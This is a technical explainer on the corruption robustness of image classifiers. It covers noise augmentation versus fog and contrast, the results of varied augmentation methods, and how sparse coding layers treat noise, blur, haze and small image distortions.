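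$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+n)-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x-y)^2\big]+\sigma^2\sum_{u,v}\lvert W[u,v]\rvert^2,$$

where $W$ is the suitably scaled Fourier transform of the weights. The last term is a charge on weight, at the same rate for every frequency. But photographs do not have equal energy at every frequency. A wave ten times fainter than another needs ten times the weight to have the same influence on the total. The charge grows with the square of the weight, so using the fainter wave costs 100 times as much.

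In the first toy classifier, $a+10b$, training on noise would shrink the factor of 10 to zero, because the factor now amplifies noise and still doesn't help classification. In the two-band example, where the low band is ten times as strong as the high band, the best weights against equal noise in both bands have the same 10-to-1 ratio, so only 1% of the score comes from the high band. The resulting classifier is almost the same as classifier B, which ignores the high band, and is about as vulnerable to fog.

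A deep network with non-linear steps can learn to suppress faint grain while keeping a sharp outline of the same frequency, whereas a low-pass filter deletes both. The network also has a reason to keep fine detail, because most of it remains useful during training. Even at 0.1, the highest noise level used in CIFAR-10 training, noise overwhelms the signal only in the corners of the idealised photograph's spectrum.

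Training on noisy images should still help somewhat with blur, because added noise hides fine detail and soon makes a blurred picture hard to tell from a sharp one. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) uses this effect to train image generators on damaged pictures. Fog-like changes and reduced contrast are harder to hide with noise because they alter the strong low frequencies.

### Changes in the heat map

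Yin and colleagues made Fourier heat maps for three CIFAR-10 networks: one trained on clean images, one trained with noise augmentation and one trained adversarially. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduced the error from added waves at higher frequencies but slightly increased it at the very lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation had the same effects on ImageNet, where they did not test adversarial training.

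They then replaced the single waves with random noise restricted to a square of the spectrum and scaled to a norm of 8 in each colour channel, which changes a typical pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. The clean-trained network's advantage at the lowest frequencies appeared when the noise occupied only a 3-by-3 square. When the noise occupied the highest frequencies, the other two networks did far better. The low-frequency disturbance is a strong colour cast with smooth shading, which is more extreme than the effect of most weather.

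Adversarial training resembles noise augmentation because of where the attacks fall in the spectrum. PGD, the many-step attack, spread its changes almost evenly over all frequencies when it attacked the clean-trained network, much like pixel noise. Its changes were mostly at low frequencies when it attacked the adversarially trained network, and photographs also have most of their energy there. Yin and colleagues warn that such spectra depend on how the attacker searches, and they tried only one attack.

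### Results on each corruption

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five severities. A dash means that Yin and colleagues did not report the combination.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, clean-trained | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, clean-trained | ImageNet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
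| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | – | – |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | – | – |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 36.6 | 36.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
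| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | 82.6 | – | – |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 69.8 | 66.9 |

Besides noise itself, noise augmentation on CIFAR-10 helps most with glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all disturb fine detail locally. It does little for smooth blurs. Accuracy falls slightly on defocus blur, though less than on clean images, and falls only slightly more on motion blur than on clean images. A low-pass front end raised accuracy on motion blur to 86.1%. Noise augmentation probably does little for smooth blurs because, as suggested for the gradient penalty, the network becomes less sensitive to fine detail but still relies on it.

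The adversarially trained network is 9 points less accurate on clean images, so its raw scores are hard to compare with those of the others. Each network's drop from its own clean accuracy is easier to compare.

| Points lost relative to clean accuracy (CIFAR-10) | Clean-trained | Noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 11.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Fog | 6.3 | 21.8 | 14.6 |
| Contrast | 14.0 | 36.7 | 10.3 |

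Noise augmentation and adversarial training both halve the loss from snow and at least double the loss from fog, so these two corruptions again behave differently even though both are labelled "low-frequency". For the contrast corruption, noise augmentation more than doubles the loss, while adversarial training reduces it slightly. The reduction may not be typical, because Yin and colleagues cite earlier work by Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%.

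Frequency weighting alone cannot explain the 25-point drop on contrast under noise augmentation. Reducing contrast weakens every frequency by the same proportion, so it would leave a linear classifier's ranking of the bands unchanged. A better explanation may be that the network has learned to treat faint variation as noise. At CIFAR-10-C severity 5, the contrast corruption reduces a pixel standard deviation of 0.25 to about 0.04, well below the training noise maximum of 0.1. This would also explain why accuracy falls further on contrast than on fog, which weakens the image less. However, adversarial training also discourages responses to small changes, and the adversarially trained network here handles low contrast quite well.

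### Noise and blur are separate problems

Recent experiments support the distinction between noise and blur more directly. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) briefly fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on 10,000 more images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise added. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, although no attacker chooses the changes. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It barely changed accuracy on noisy images, and training on noise barely changed accuracy on blurred ones. Accuracy on clean images also barely changed.

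Noise augmentation, by contrast, gave the CIFAR-10 network a 6-point gain on Gaussian blur. Gao and colleagues only briefly fine-tuned a network already trained on millions of images, so the fine-tuning may have adjusted the network's behaviour without much changing which features it uses. They found some evidence for this when they described the network's internal activity as combinations of a few learned features: the descriptions of clean and blurred images were about as similar after fine-tuning as before. They also tested on only 1,000 images, so they could easily have missed a transfer effect of one or two points.

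Blurring a small share of the training images can recover most of the accuracy lost to the same blur. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), a network trained only on sharp images scored about 20% on images with a blur 2 pixels wide. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised this above 80%. The network could therefore classify most of these images without the missing detail, which agrees with Jo and Bengio's finding that low-pass filtering lowers accuracy largely because the network is unfamiliar with filtered images. Accuracy on sharp images fell when a large share of the training images had strong blur.

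One network in a comparison by Ranabhat and colleagues uses push-pull layers, in which an opposing detector partly cancels each detector's response. Its average accuracy on four kinds of noise was 14 percentage points higher than the baseline's, but on five kinds of blur both networks averaged 70.9%. A network can evidently become better at suppressing noise while still relying on sharp detail.

### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

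If high-frequency noise makes a network rely on low frequencies and fail in fog, low-frequency noise might do the opposite. Yin and colleagues tested this with what they call fog noise:

$$n=\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Each $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave of norm 1. Its strength $\sigma_{i,j}$ matches the typical size, at that frequency, of the difference between a foggy image and its clean original, so the noise has the same average spectrum as fog but a random pattern. A CIFAR-10 network was trained on images with this noise and tested on the fog images in CIFAR-10-C.

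| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained (%) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Trained on fog noise (%) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The network did worse at every severity, and the gap grew from 5 points to 28. Its heat map showed that it had become less sensitive to low-frequency waves, where fog has most of its energy, but this did not make it robust to fog.

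Yin and colleagues suggest that because photographs are mostly low-frequency, a network can learn to ignore fine detail with little loss of accuracy, but would lose too much accuracy if it ignored coarse structure.

A reviewer of the paper by Yin and colleagues questioned whether fog noise was a good model of fog, and called the explanation "speculative musings". In a reply that NeurIPS published with the paper, the researchers said that they had not tried to model fog, since a network trained on fog trivially does well on it. They wanted to know whether training on low-frequency noise would bias a network towards high frequencies and so protect it from an unfamiliar low-frequency corruption. That aim is reasonable, but it does not answer the objection. If fog differs from fog noise in some way that matters, the failure of this training to protect against fog is weak evidence of how hard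 it is to discount low frequencies.

Real fog differs from fog noise because part of its effect is to make the photograph fainter. The difference between a foggy image and the original is $w(m\,p-x)$, where $p$ is the haze, $m$ the brightest pixel and $w$ the weight on the haze. The $-wx$ term is the fading, which fog noise replaces with random interference of the same strength. At CIFAR-10-C severity 3, $w$ is about 0.43 for an image with a pure white pixel, so even at frequencies where the haze is negligible, fog noise adds interference with up to 18% of the photograph's own power. Real fog adds none there and only makes the detail fainter. Training on fog noise therefore encourages a network to rely less on detail that it could have used in fog.

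It also leaves out some effects of real fog. The training pictures never lose contrast. Fog noise darkens regions as often as it brightens them, whereas haze shifts the whole picture towards a bright, smooth pattern.

Two results are hard to reconcile with the asymmetry explanation. First, the network trained on fog noise became less sensitive to low frequencies, so it had learned to discount some low-frequency changes. Second, other low-frequency training does help. Saikia and colleagues further trained their AugMix network for the 100-class ImageNet subset on images with altered contrast. Its errors fell on fog, frost, brightness and some kinds of noise, but rose on blur. The average corruption error fell from 40.9% to 39.1%, and the clean error stayed at 11.8%.

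So networks can learn to handle low-frequency changes without losing accuracy on clean images. Altering contrast reproduces the fading that fog causes, but fog noise does not. The success of training with altered contrast fits the view that the kind of change matters as well as its spectrum. But the asymmetry could still make robustness to low-frequency changes harder to learn. Training one network on random low-frequency noise and another on real haze patterns without fading would better distinguish the two explanations.

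### Varied augmentation

AutoAugment is a set of image transformations, such as rotations, shears and colour changes, that an automatic search selected for high accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, because both are in the benchmark, and trained on the rest. In a separate "all-but-one" experiment, they trained each network on every available corruption except the one it was tested on, so the last column below comes from many separate networks. That column omits snow and motion blur because Yin and colleagues could not apply them to the training images.

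| CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | Clean-trained | AutoAugment | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 78.3 | 93.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 88.4 | 94.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 84.9 | – |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 89.4 | – |
| Fog | 90.0 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 95.3 | 90.2 |

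AutoAugment improves accuracy on images with noise, blur or fog, and reduces it only on pixelated images. It gives a mean corruption error (mCE) of 64, compared with 98 for noise augmentation and 108 for adversarial training. On ImageNet, it raises accuracy from 44.9% to 58.0% on Gaussian noise and from 57.2% to 65.3% on fog, and lowers it only on zoom blur. The trade-off between noise and fog therefore comes from particular training methods and is not inherent to all networks.

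Part of the explanation may be that AutoAugment gives less robustness to noise, with 78.3% accuracy on shot noise, 14 points below the result of training on noise. A network might be able to improve a little on every corruption but have to lose accuracy on fog to reach 92% on noise. The all-but-one results are evidence against this, because networks trained on nearly the same mixture reach 93.4% on shot noise and 90.6% on fog. The high score on shot noise is not surprising, since the training mixture included speckle noise, which is similar. The fog result is more interesting, because training on contrast and brightness along with noise and blur barely improved accuracy over the clean-trained network but did not reduce it.

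It is less clear how much of AutoAugment's success on contrast comes from variety in general. The original set of operations also includes automatic contrast stretching and histogram equalisation, which spreads an image's brightness values evenly. If those two remained, the network still trained on large changes in contrast. At some frequencies in AutoAugment's heat map, the clean-trained network is more robust than the AutoAugment network.

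Later methods increase the variety further. AugMix passes an image through several random chains of operations, blends the results with each other and with the original, and penalises the network if its predictions for the versions differ. DeepAugment randomly alters the weights of networks built for compression or for increasing resolution, then passes images through them. According to Saikia and colleagues, a ResNet-50 has an ImageNet-C mCE of 76.7 with ordinary training, 65.3 with AugMix, 60.4 with DeepAugment and 53.6 with both. They also found that training an AugMix network further on Gaussian noise and blur cut its average corruption error on the 100-class subset to 32.5%, but made it worse on low-frequency corruptions and raised its clean error to 13.2%.

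The gains also depend on the rest of the training setup. Yang and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50's mCE only to 72.8 with AugMix, and to 70.3 with TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image. They used a short training schedule and a standard library module that alters the images but omits AugMix's penalty for inconsistent predictions. That omission may account for much of AugMix's weaker result.

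Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined TrivialAugment with computer-generated training images that another network had repainted in different artistic styles. They report an average accuracy of 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C, which leaves little room for a severe trade-off. If the average covers the standard fifteen corruptions, their error rates add up to about 97 percentage points, and a single error rate as high as noise augmentation's 43% on contrast would make up almost half of that total.

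A classifier can also improve on every corruption because it has become more accurate overall. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) trains on images altered with the guidance of an attribution method, which estimates the parts of a picture that a prediction depends on. This raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, by between 2 and 4 points each on Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, brightness and contrast. But its accuracy on clean images also rose by 3.2 points, so the drop in accuracy from clean to noisy images shrank only from 16.7 to 16.0 points, and the drops for blur and contrast grew slightly.

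Results are more mixed in real weather. Yang and colleagues developed a method that keeps the first-layer detectors whose outputs change least under corruption and replaces the others with altered copies of the ones it keeps. They tested it on six segmentation networks with street scenes. In fog, five improved and one stayed the same, while in snow, four improved and two got worse. The method also usually lowers accuracy on clean images. For example, a ResNet-50 fell from 75.7% to 74.5% on ImageNet.

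### FastDINOv2: coarse images first, then patches of noise

*FastDINOv2* is a faster way to train DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. It combines two training changes that have opposite effects on some corruptions. The first 75% of training uses half-resolution images, which lack fine detail. The rest uses full-resolution images, each with Gaussian noise in a random square. To test the network, the researchers freeze it and train a linear classifier on its output, using only clean images.

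The table takes the paper's accuracies for each corruption on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and averages them within the paper's frequency groups. The first three columns compare a standard network trained for 250 epochs, or passes through the data, with networks trained for 200. The last two compare standard training to training with noise patches alone, both for 200 epochs.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard, 250 epochs | Coarse images first | Both changes | Standard, 200 epochs | Noise patches only |
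|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (brightness, contrast, fog, frost) | 53.4 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 46.4 | 48.6 |
| Middle (five blurs and snow) | 41.9 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| High (four kinds of noise) | 32.8 | 30.9 | 57.3 | 22.9 | 47.4 |
| Mixed (elastic, JPEG, pixelation, saturation, spatter) | 58.8 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Clean | 78.6 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 74.1 |

Starting training with coarse images raised accuracy on contrast by 3.8 points and on fog by 1.2, but lowered it on Gaussian noise by 2.5. (The caption of the paper's main table describes this as a low-frequency bias, but the text describes the opposite bias.) Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on Gaussian blur and rose by 2.2 on motion blur.

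The noise patches, which the paper describes as pushing the network towards low frequencies, raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%. They also raised accuracy on fog by 1.8 points and on contrast by 1.9, but lowered it on snow by 1.4. From Yin and colleagues' results, we would expect the opposite change in all three.

One possible reason is that most of each image stays free of noise, so the network still benefits from fine detail and has to learn where that detail is unreliable. DINOv2's standard training also varies colour and contrast, which could protect against the loss of accuracy on low-contrast images. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and the small changes on fog and snow could partly be due to chance.

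With both changes together, accuracy rises from 32.1% to 57.5% on Gaussian noise, from 51.5% to 56.1% on contrast and from 47.1% to 47.9% on fog. Average accuracy over all nineteen corruptions rises from 46.8% to 52.9%, but about 86% of that improvement comes from the four kinds of noise. Accuracy rises by less than a point on snow and falls by 2.6 points on pixelation. The heat map improves in most regions but gets worse at middle-to-high frequencies.

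The gain in robustness did not carry over to a larger network trained on all of ImageNet. The method cut that network's training time from 16.6 days to 10.3, but its average error on ImageNet-C was 56.7%, against 56.5% for standard training, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 77.8% to 76.2%.

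## What sparse coding removes from an image and what it lets through

Sparse coding removes weak patterns whatever their frequency, unlike a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies even when they are strong. In photographs the weak patterns are mostly the fine ones, so the two often have similar effects. They differ most on strong edges and on faded pictures.

### Atoms, dictionaries and codes

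A sparse coding system describes an image as a weighted sum of a few patterns, called atoms. The full set of atoms is the dictionary, and the list of weights, one for each atom in the dictionary, is the code. *Variations on the CSC model* (2018) notes that the dictionary is typically overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the image has pixels. The same image then has many possible descriptions, and the system has to select one.

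Let $x$ be the image, written as a list of pixel values, let the columns $d_i$ of the matrix $D$ be the atoms, and let $z$ be the code. The system chooses the code that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is half the squared error between the image and its reconstruction $Dz$. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A larger $\lambda$ gives a code with fewer active atoms and a less exact reconstruction.

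The atoms need a fixed length, usually 1. Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, explain that training could otherwise double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero without making the coefficients any sparser.

Training usually alternates between finding codes for a batch of images and adjusting the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error. On patches of natural photographs, the atoms come to resemble short, oriented stripes, like pieces of edges. The atoms also depend on the sparsity penalty. In Luther and Seung (2022), *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, dictionaries trained on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, contained spots and pen strokes at a $\lambda$ of 0.03 and whole digits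 at 3.

For larger images, convolutional sparse coding reuses the same small atoms at every position. Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, replaced the first convolutional layer of a ResNet with a convolutional sparse coding layer. They trained its atoms on the class labels along with the rest of the network, so the atoms serve classification and need not reconstruct photographs well.

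### Soft thresholding

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the atoms are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and no two overlap. The problem then splits into a separate one for each atom. If $c$ is the match between the image and an atom (their pixel values multiplied together and summed), the best coefficient minimises $\tfrac12(c-z)^2+\lambda\lvert z\rvert$. Raising $z$ slightly above zero, by $\delta$, reduces the error term by about $c\delta$ and costs $\lambda\delta$, so the atom is worth using only if $c$ exceeds $\lambda$. The full solution is

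$$S_\lambda(c)=\begin{cases}c-\lambda & c>\lambda\\ 0 & \lvert c\rvert\le\lambda\\ c+\lambda & c<-\lambda\end{cases}$$

This is soft thresholding, which sets weak coefficients to zero and moves all others towards zero by $\lambda$. Some systems use a hard threshold, which also sets weak coefficients to zero but leaves the others unchanged. *WARP-LCA* (Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) uses a hard threshold to get sparser codes.

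### Two solvers

When atoms overlap, the coefficients depend on each other and the system has to find them step by step. ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, starts from a code of zeros and repeats two operations. It moves the code a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, then applies soft thresholding:

$$z^{(k)}=S_{\eta\lambda}\!\left(y^{(k)}-\eta D^{\top}(Dy^{(k)}-x)\right)$$

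In plain ISTA, $y^{(k)}$ is the previous code. FISTA, the faster version, adds momentum by continuing some way in the direction of the last change:

$$y^{(k)}=z^{(k-1)}+\frac{t_{k-1}-1}{t_k}\left(z^{(k-1)}-z^{(k-2)}\right),\qquad t_k=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4t_{k-1}^2}}{2},\quad t_1=1$$

Dai and colleagues run only two iterations of FISTA in each layer by default. With these formulas the momentum is zero until the third iteration, so their layer amounts to two steps of plain ISTA. Luther and Seung needed about 200,000 ISTA steps to reach the exact minimum for MNIST digits. A classifier layer that runs only a few steps may therefore behave differently from the exact solution the theory describes.

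The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) reaches the same minimum through a network of simulated neurons, one for each atom. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, describe each neuron by an internal state $u_k$ that changes over time:

$$\tau\,\dot u_k=d_k\cdot x-u_k-\sum_{n\ne k}(d_k\cdot d_n)\,z_n,\qquad z_k=S_\lambda(u_k)$$

A neuron's state rises the better its atom matches the image. Other active neurons with overlapping atoms lower it, each in proportion to the overlap and to its own activity. Paiton and colleagues also set negative outputs to zero. The algorithm suits chips that imitate neurons and is still in use. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) runs it on one such chip, Intel's Loihi 2.

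For example, suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.6, the image is exactly twice the first atom, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The matches are 2 and 1.2, so thresholding alone would activate both atoms. With competition, the first neuron settles at 1.5 and lowers the second by $0.6\times1.5=0.9$, to 0.3. That is below the threshold, so the code contains only the atom that is in the image.

### Why noise disappears and detail fades

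Pixel noise has no preferred pattern, so it matches every atom slightly. If the atoms are orthonormal, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives each coefficient a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a norm of about 3.2 in each colour channel, but it is spread over 1,024 coefficients and contributes only about 0.1 to each. If part of a photograph has the same norm but is concentrated in ten atoms, it contributes about 1 to each. A threshold of 0.2 would keep the photograph's atoms and set 95% of the coefficients that contain only noise to zero. It would also shrink the other 5%, leaving only about 1% of the noise energy on the atoms that contain only noise.

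The same threshold also removes weak parts of the photograph. If the atoms were Fourier waves, sparse coding would act almost like a low-pass filter, because a typical wave's strength is inversely proportional to its frequency. In the idealised 224-pixel photograph from earlier, a threshold of 0.38 removes typical waves above about 26 cycles, and halving the threshold doubles the cut-off to about 52.

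Strong edges survive, however, because each learned atom covers only a small area. Suppose a region contains fine detail with a total energy of 16. If the detail is faint texture spread evenly over 64 atoms, each coefficient is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.8 sets them all to zero. If it is one sharp edge that matches a single atom, the coefficient is 4, and the threshold reduces it only to 3.2. A low-pass filter would treat the texture and the edge alike if they had the same frequencies.

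Sparse coding's resemblance to a low-pass filter also depends on preprocessing. Researchers often whiten images first, which boosts high frequencies until all frequencies have about equal energy. This amplifies both a photograph's weak fine detail and any fine-grained noise, so a single threshold would remove less of both.

### Noise, blur, fog and snow in a small example

Suppose an image is coded with three orthonormal atoms and a threshold of 0.8. Its coefficients are 10 on a low-frequency atom, 1 on a high-frequency atom and 0 on the third atom.

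| Input | Low-frequency atom | High-frequency atom | Unused atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 → 9.2 | 1 → 0.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Noise adds 0.5 to each | 10.5 → 9.7 | 1.5 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0 |
| Noise subtracts 0.5 from each | 9.5 → 8.7 | 0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |
| Blur removes 90% of fine detail | 10 → 9.2 | 0.1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Haze adds 5 to the low frequency | 15 → 14.2 | 1 → 0.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Contrast falls by half | 5 → 4.2 | 0.5 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

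Even on the clean image, thresholding costs the high-frequency coefficient 80% of its strength and the low-frequency one only 8%.

The noise disappears from the unused atom. It passes through the low-frequency atom at full strength, changing the output by 0.5 in either direction, but this is small compared with 9.2. The high-frequency output varies between 0 and 0.7 and is unreliable. Sparse coding therefore removes noise mainly from the atoms that an image does not use. It works well when an image uses few atoms, but it does not remove the noise from those atoms.

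Blur leaves a high-frequency coefficient of 0.1, and thresholding deletes that too. The layer doesn't restore detail that the input lacks, and its objective doesn't reward doing so. A classifier trained on the layer's output might still handle blur better, as with the low-pass front end, because it has learned from images that already lacked faint detail.

The haze in fog passes through the layer because it is strong and smooth. The output of 14.2 is 5 above the clean output, so the layer has removed none of the disturbance. Fog also fades the photograph, and the contrast row shows that thresholding does harm in this case. A linear layer would reduce both coefficients by half, and later layers could scale them back up. Thresholding instead sets the high-frequency coefficient to zero, and no later scaling can recover it. Thresholds like this one might explain the low-pass network's unexpected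 losses on the contrast corruption.

The likely effect on snow is inferred from this arithmetic, not measured. A few edge-like atoms describe a thin, bright streak well and with large coefficients. A coefficient of 4 would shrink only to 3.2, while faint detail in the object behind the streak might vanish. Faint streaks would also fall below the threshold, but bright ones would remain, so sparse coding should help less with snow than a low-pass filter, which weakens thin streaks however bright they are. The layer can't restore bright areas that snow's whitening step has already turned pure white.

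Impulse noise could cause similar trouble because it leaves strong, isolated dots rather than faint grain. Dai and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ at test time helped with Gaussian, shot and speckle noise at every severity, but not with impulse noise at the three mildest severities.

### The stable-recovery theorem

The main theoretical argument for sparse coding layers is a theorem about noisy inputs, which Dai and colleagues state informally. Suppose the clean input is exactly $Dz_0$, where the code $z_0$ is sufficiently sparse, and the layer receives $x=Dz_0+e$. If $\lambda$ is proportional to the norm of the disturbance $e$, the code $z_*$ that minimises the objective has two properties:

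1. It uses no atom that $z_0$ does not use.
2. Its error is at most a constant times the disturbance: $\lVert z_*-z_0\rVert_2\le C\lVert e\rVert_2$.

*Working Locally Thinking Globally* (Papyan, Sulam and Elad, 2017) proves guarantees of this type for convolutional dictionaries, with and without noise. The guarantees depend on how many atoms are active in each neighbourhood of the image and how much the atoms overlap.

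The theorem does not require $e$ to be random, so in principle it also covers blur and fog if we define $e$ as the corrupted image minus the clean one. But its guarantees for them are weak. A blurred image's code can leave out the fine atoms and still meet both conclusions, because it uses no wrong atoms and its error is at most a multiple of what the blur removed. Fog makes $e$ large, so $\lambda$ has to be large too. In the example above, a threshold of 5, the size of the haze, would delete the high-frequency coefficient.

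The additive noises come closest to the ideal case. Gaussian noise nearly matches it, apart from clipping, and at mild severities its norm is small compared with the image's. Shot and speckle noise also spread thinly over many atoms. Dai and colleagues tested only these three and impulse noise, reasoning that an objective that penalises pixel-by-pixel differences suits additive noise better. Their results on $\lambda$ agree with the theorem in direction. From the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C to the strongest, the $\lambda$ their method selects rises from 0.49 to 0.94, while the noise grows two and a half times.

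It is doubtful that real images and learned dictionaries satisfy the other conditions. *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images* (2019) starts from the observation that the convolutional model represents natural images unreliably, which casts doubt on the assumption that the clean input is exactly a sparse sum of atoms. The sparsity requirement can also be extremely strict. A classical sufficient condition for the noise-free case is that the number of active atoms be below

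$$\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two atoms. In Luther and Seung's MNIST dictionary the largest overlap is 0.9, so the limit is 1.06 and the guarantee covers only images made of a single atom. The first digit in their dataset uses 122. Recovery can still succeed when a sufficient condition fails, but the theorem no longer explains why.

### Selectivity from competition

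Paiton and colleagues give a different reason to expect robustness, based on competition between atoms. In an ordinary layer, a neuron's response depends only on how well the input matches its own weights. A change to the image at right angles to those weights leaves the match unchanged, so the neuron's response stays the same even if the image no longer looks anything like the neuron's preferred pattern.

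In LCA, such a change can activate a competitor. Suppose the image for the earlier pair of atoms, with overlap 0.6, gains a pattern of norm 1 that resembles the second atom but has zero match with the first. The first match remains 2, while the second rises from 1.2 to 2. Both neurons now settle at about 0.94, so the first has dropped from 1.5 although its match has not changed. Paiton and colleagues call this property selectivity, meaning that the neuron responds strongly only when the image really resembles its atom.

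Researchers trained LCA networks on a million natural image patches and measured the responses of 100 neurons, each in 600 two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images. Almost everywhere, responses fell as the image moved away from the neuron's atom. They also used 100,000 natural patches to compare LCA with a linear network that had the same weights. Fewer patches drove an LCA neuron to at least half its maximum response, and those that did were more similar to its atom.

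The robustness test compared classifiers with and without an LCA first layer, trained on MNIST or greyscale CIFAR-10 and matched for accuracy and number of trainable weights. An attack changed each image until the network was 90% confident in a wrong label. In all but one of the two-layer comparisons, the attack had to make a larger change to fool the LCA network. On MNIST the changes also tended to look like the target digit. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10 and in deeper networks.

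These attacks search for a weakness, so the results don't show how the networks handle random noise or fog. Competition also doesn't obviously help against haze, because haze strongly activates smooth atoms, which could then suppress other atoms that overlap with them. The benefit against adversarial attacks is limited too. *LCANets* (2022) found that sparse coding layers were not very robust when the attacker had full knowledge of the layer.

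### Sensitivity from cancelling atoms

Luther and Seung found that a sparse code can change a lot when its image changes very little. They trained a dictionary of 784 atoms on 50,000 MNIST digits and measured the ratio of the size of the change in the code to the size of the change in the image. If the code were just the pixels, this ratio would be 1 for every change.

They compared three changes: random noise, a step towards a different digit, and an elastic warp that moves parts of the digit by a fraction of a pixel. The code was least sensitive to noise and most sensitive to the warp, even though the step usually changes the digit's identity and the warp does not. The warp had more effect than the step at all five values of $\lambda$. A small network trained to classify digits was instead more sensitive to the step than to the warp.

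The explanation is that learned atoms overlap. Consider two active atoms with overlap $o$, and change the image by a small amount $\epsilon$ of their difference, $d_1-d_2$. The first coefficient rises by $\epsilon$ and the second falls by $\epsilon$, a total change of $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$. But the atoms mostly cancel, so the image changes by only $\epsilon\sqrt{2-2o}$. The ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{2-2o}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-o}} .$$

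For a pair of atoms with an overlap of 0.6, about the highest among the active atoms for the first digit, the code changes 1.6 times as much as the image. Combinations of many atoms can cancel more completely. The worst combination for that digit changes the code 6.3 times as much as the image, and a single pair would need an overlap of 0.975 to match that. Overlapping atoms are often shifted or bent copies of each other, so their differences look like small movements of a stroke, and a warp consists of many such movements.

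Noise has little effect because the code for that digit responds to changes in only 122 of 784 independent directions. Noise spreads evenly over all 784, so about 84% of its energy has no effect on the code. Of the 122 directions, the most amplified looks like fine-grained noise and the least amplified looks like a blurred digit. The comparison with low-pass filtering is therefore imperfect, because the code does not respond to most fine-grained disturbances but strongly amplifies the few that its active atoms can represent.

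Luther and Seung mention colleagues who thought the restricted isometry property ruled out this kind of sensitivity. A dictionary has the property if every sparse code has nearly the same norm as the image it produces. Luther and Seung's dictionary is far from having it, since the ratio of the two norms varies twentyfold. The stable-recovery theorem accounts for this through its constant $C$, which can be large when atoms overlap heavily.

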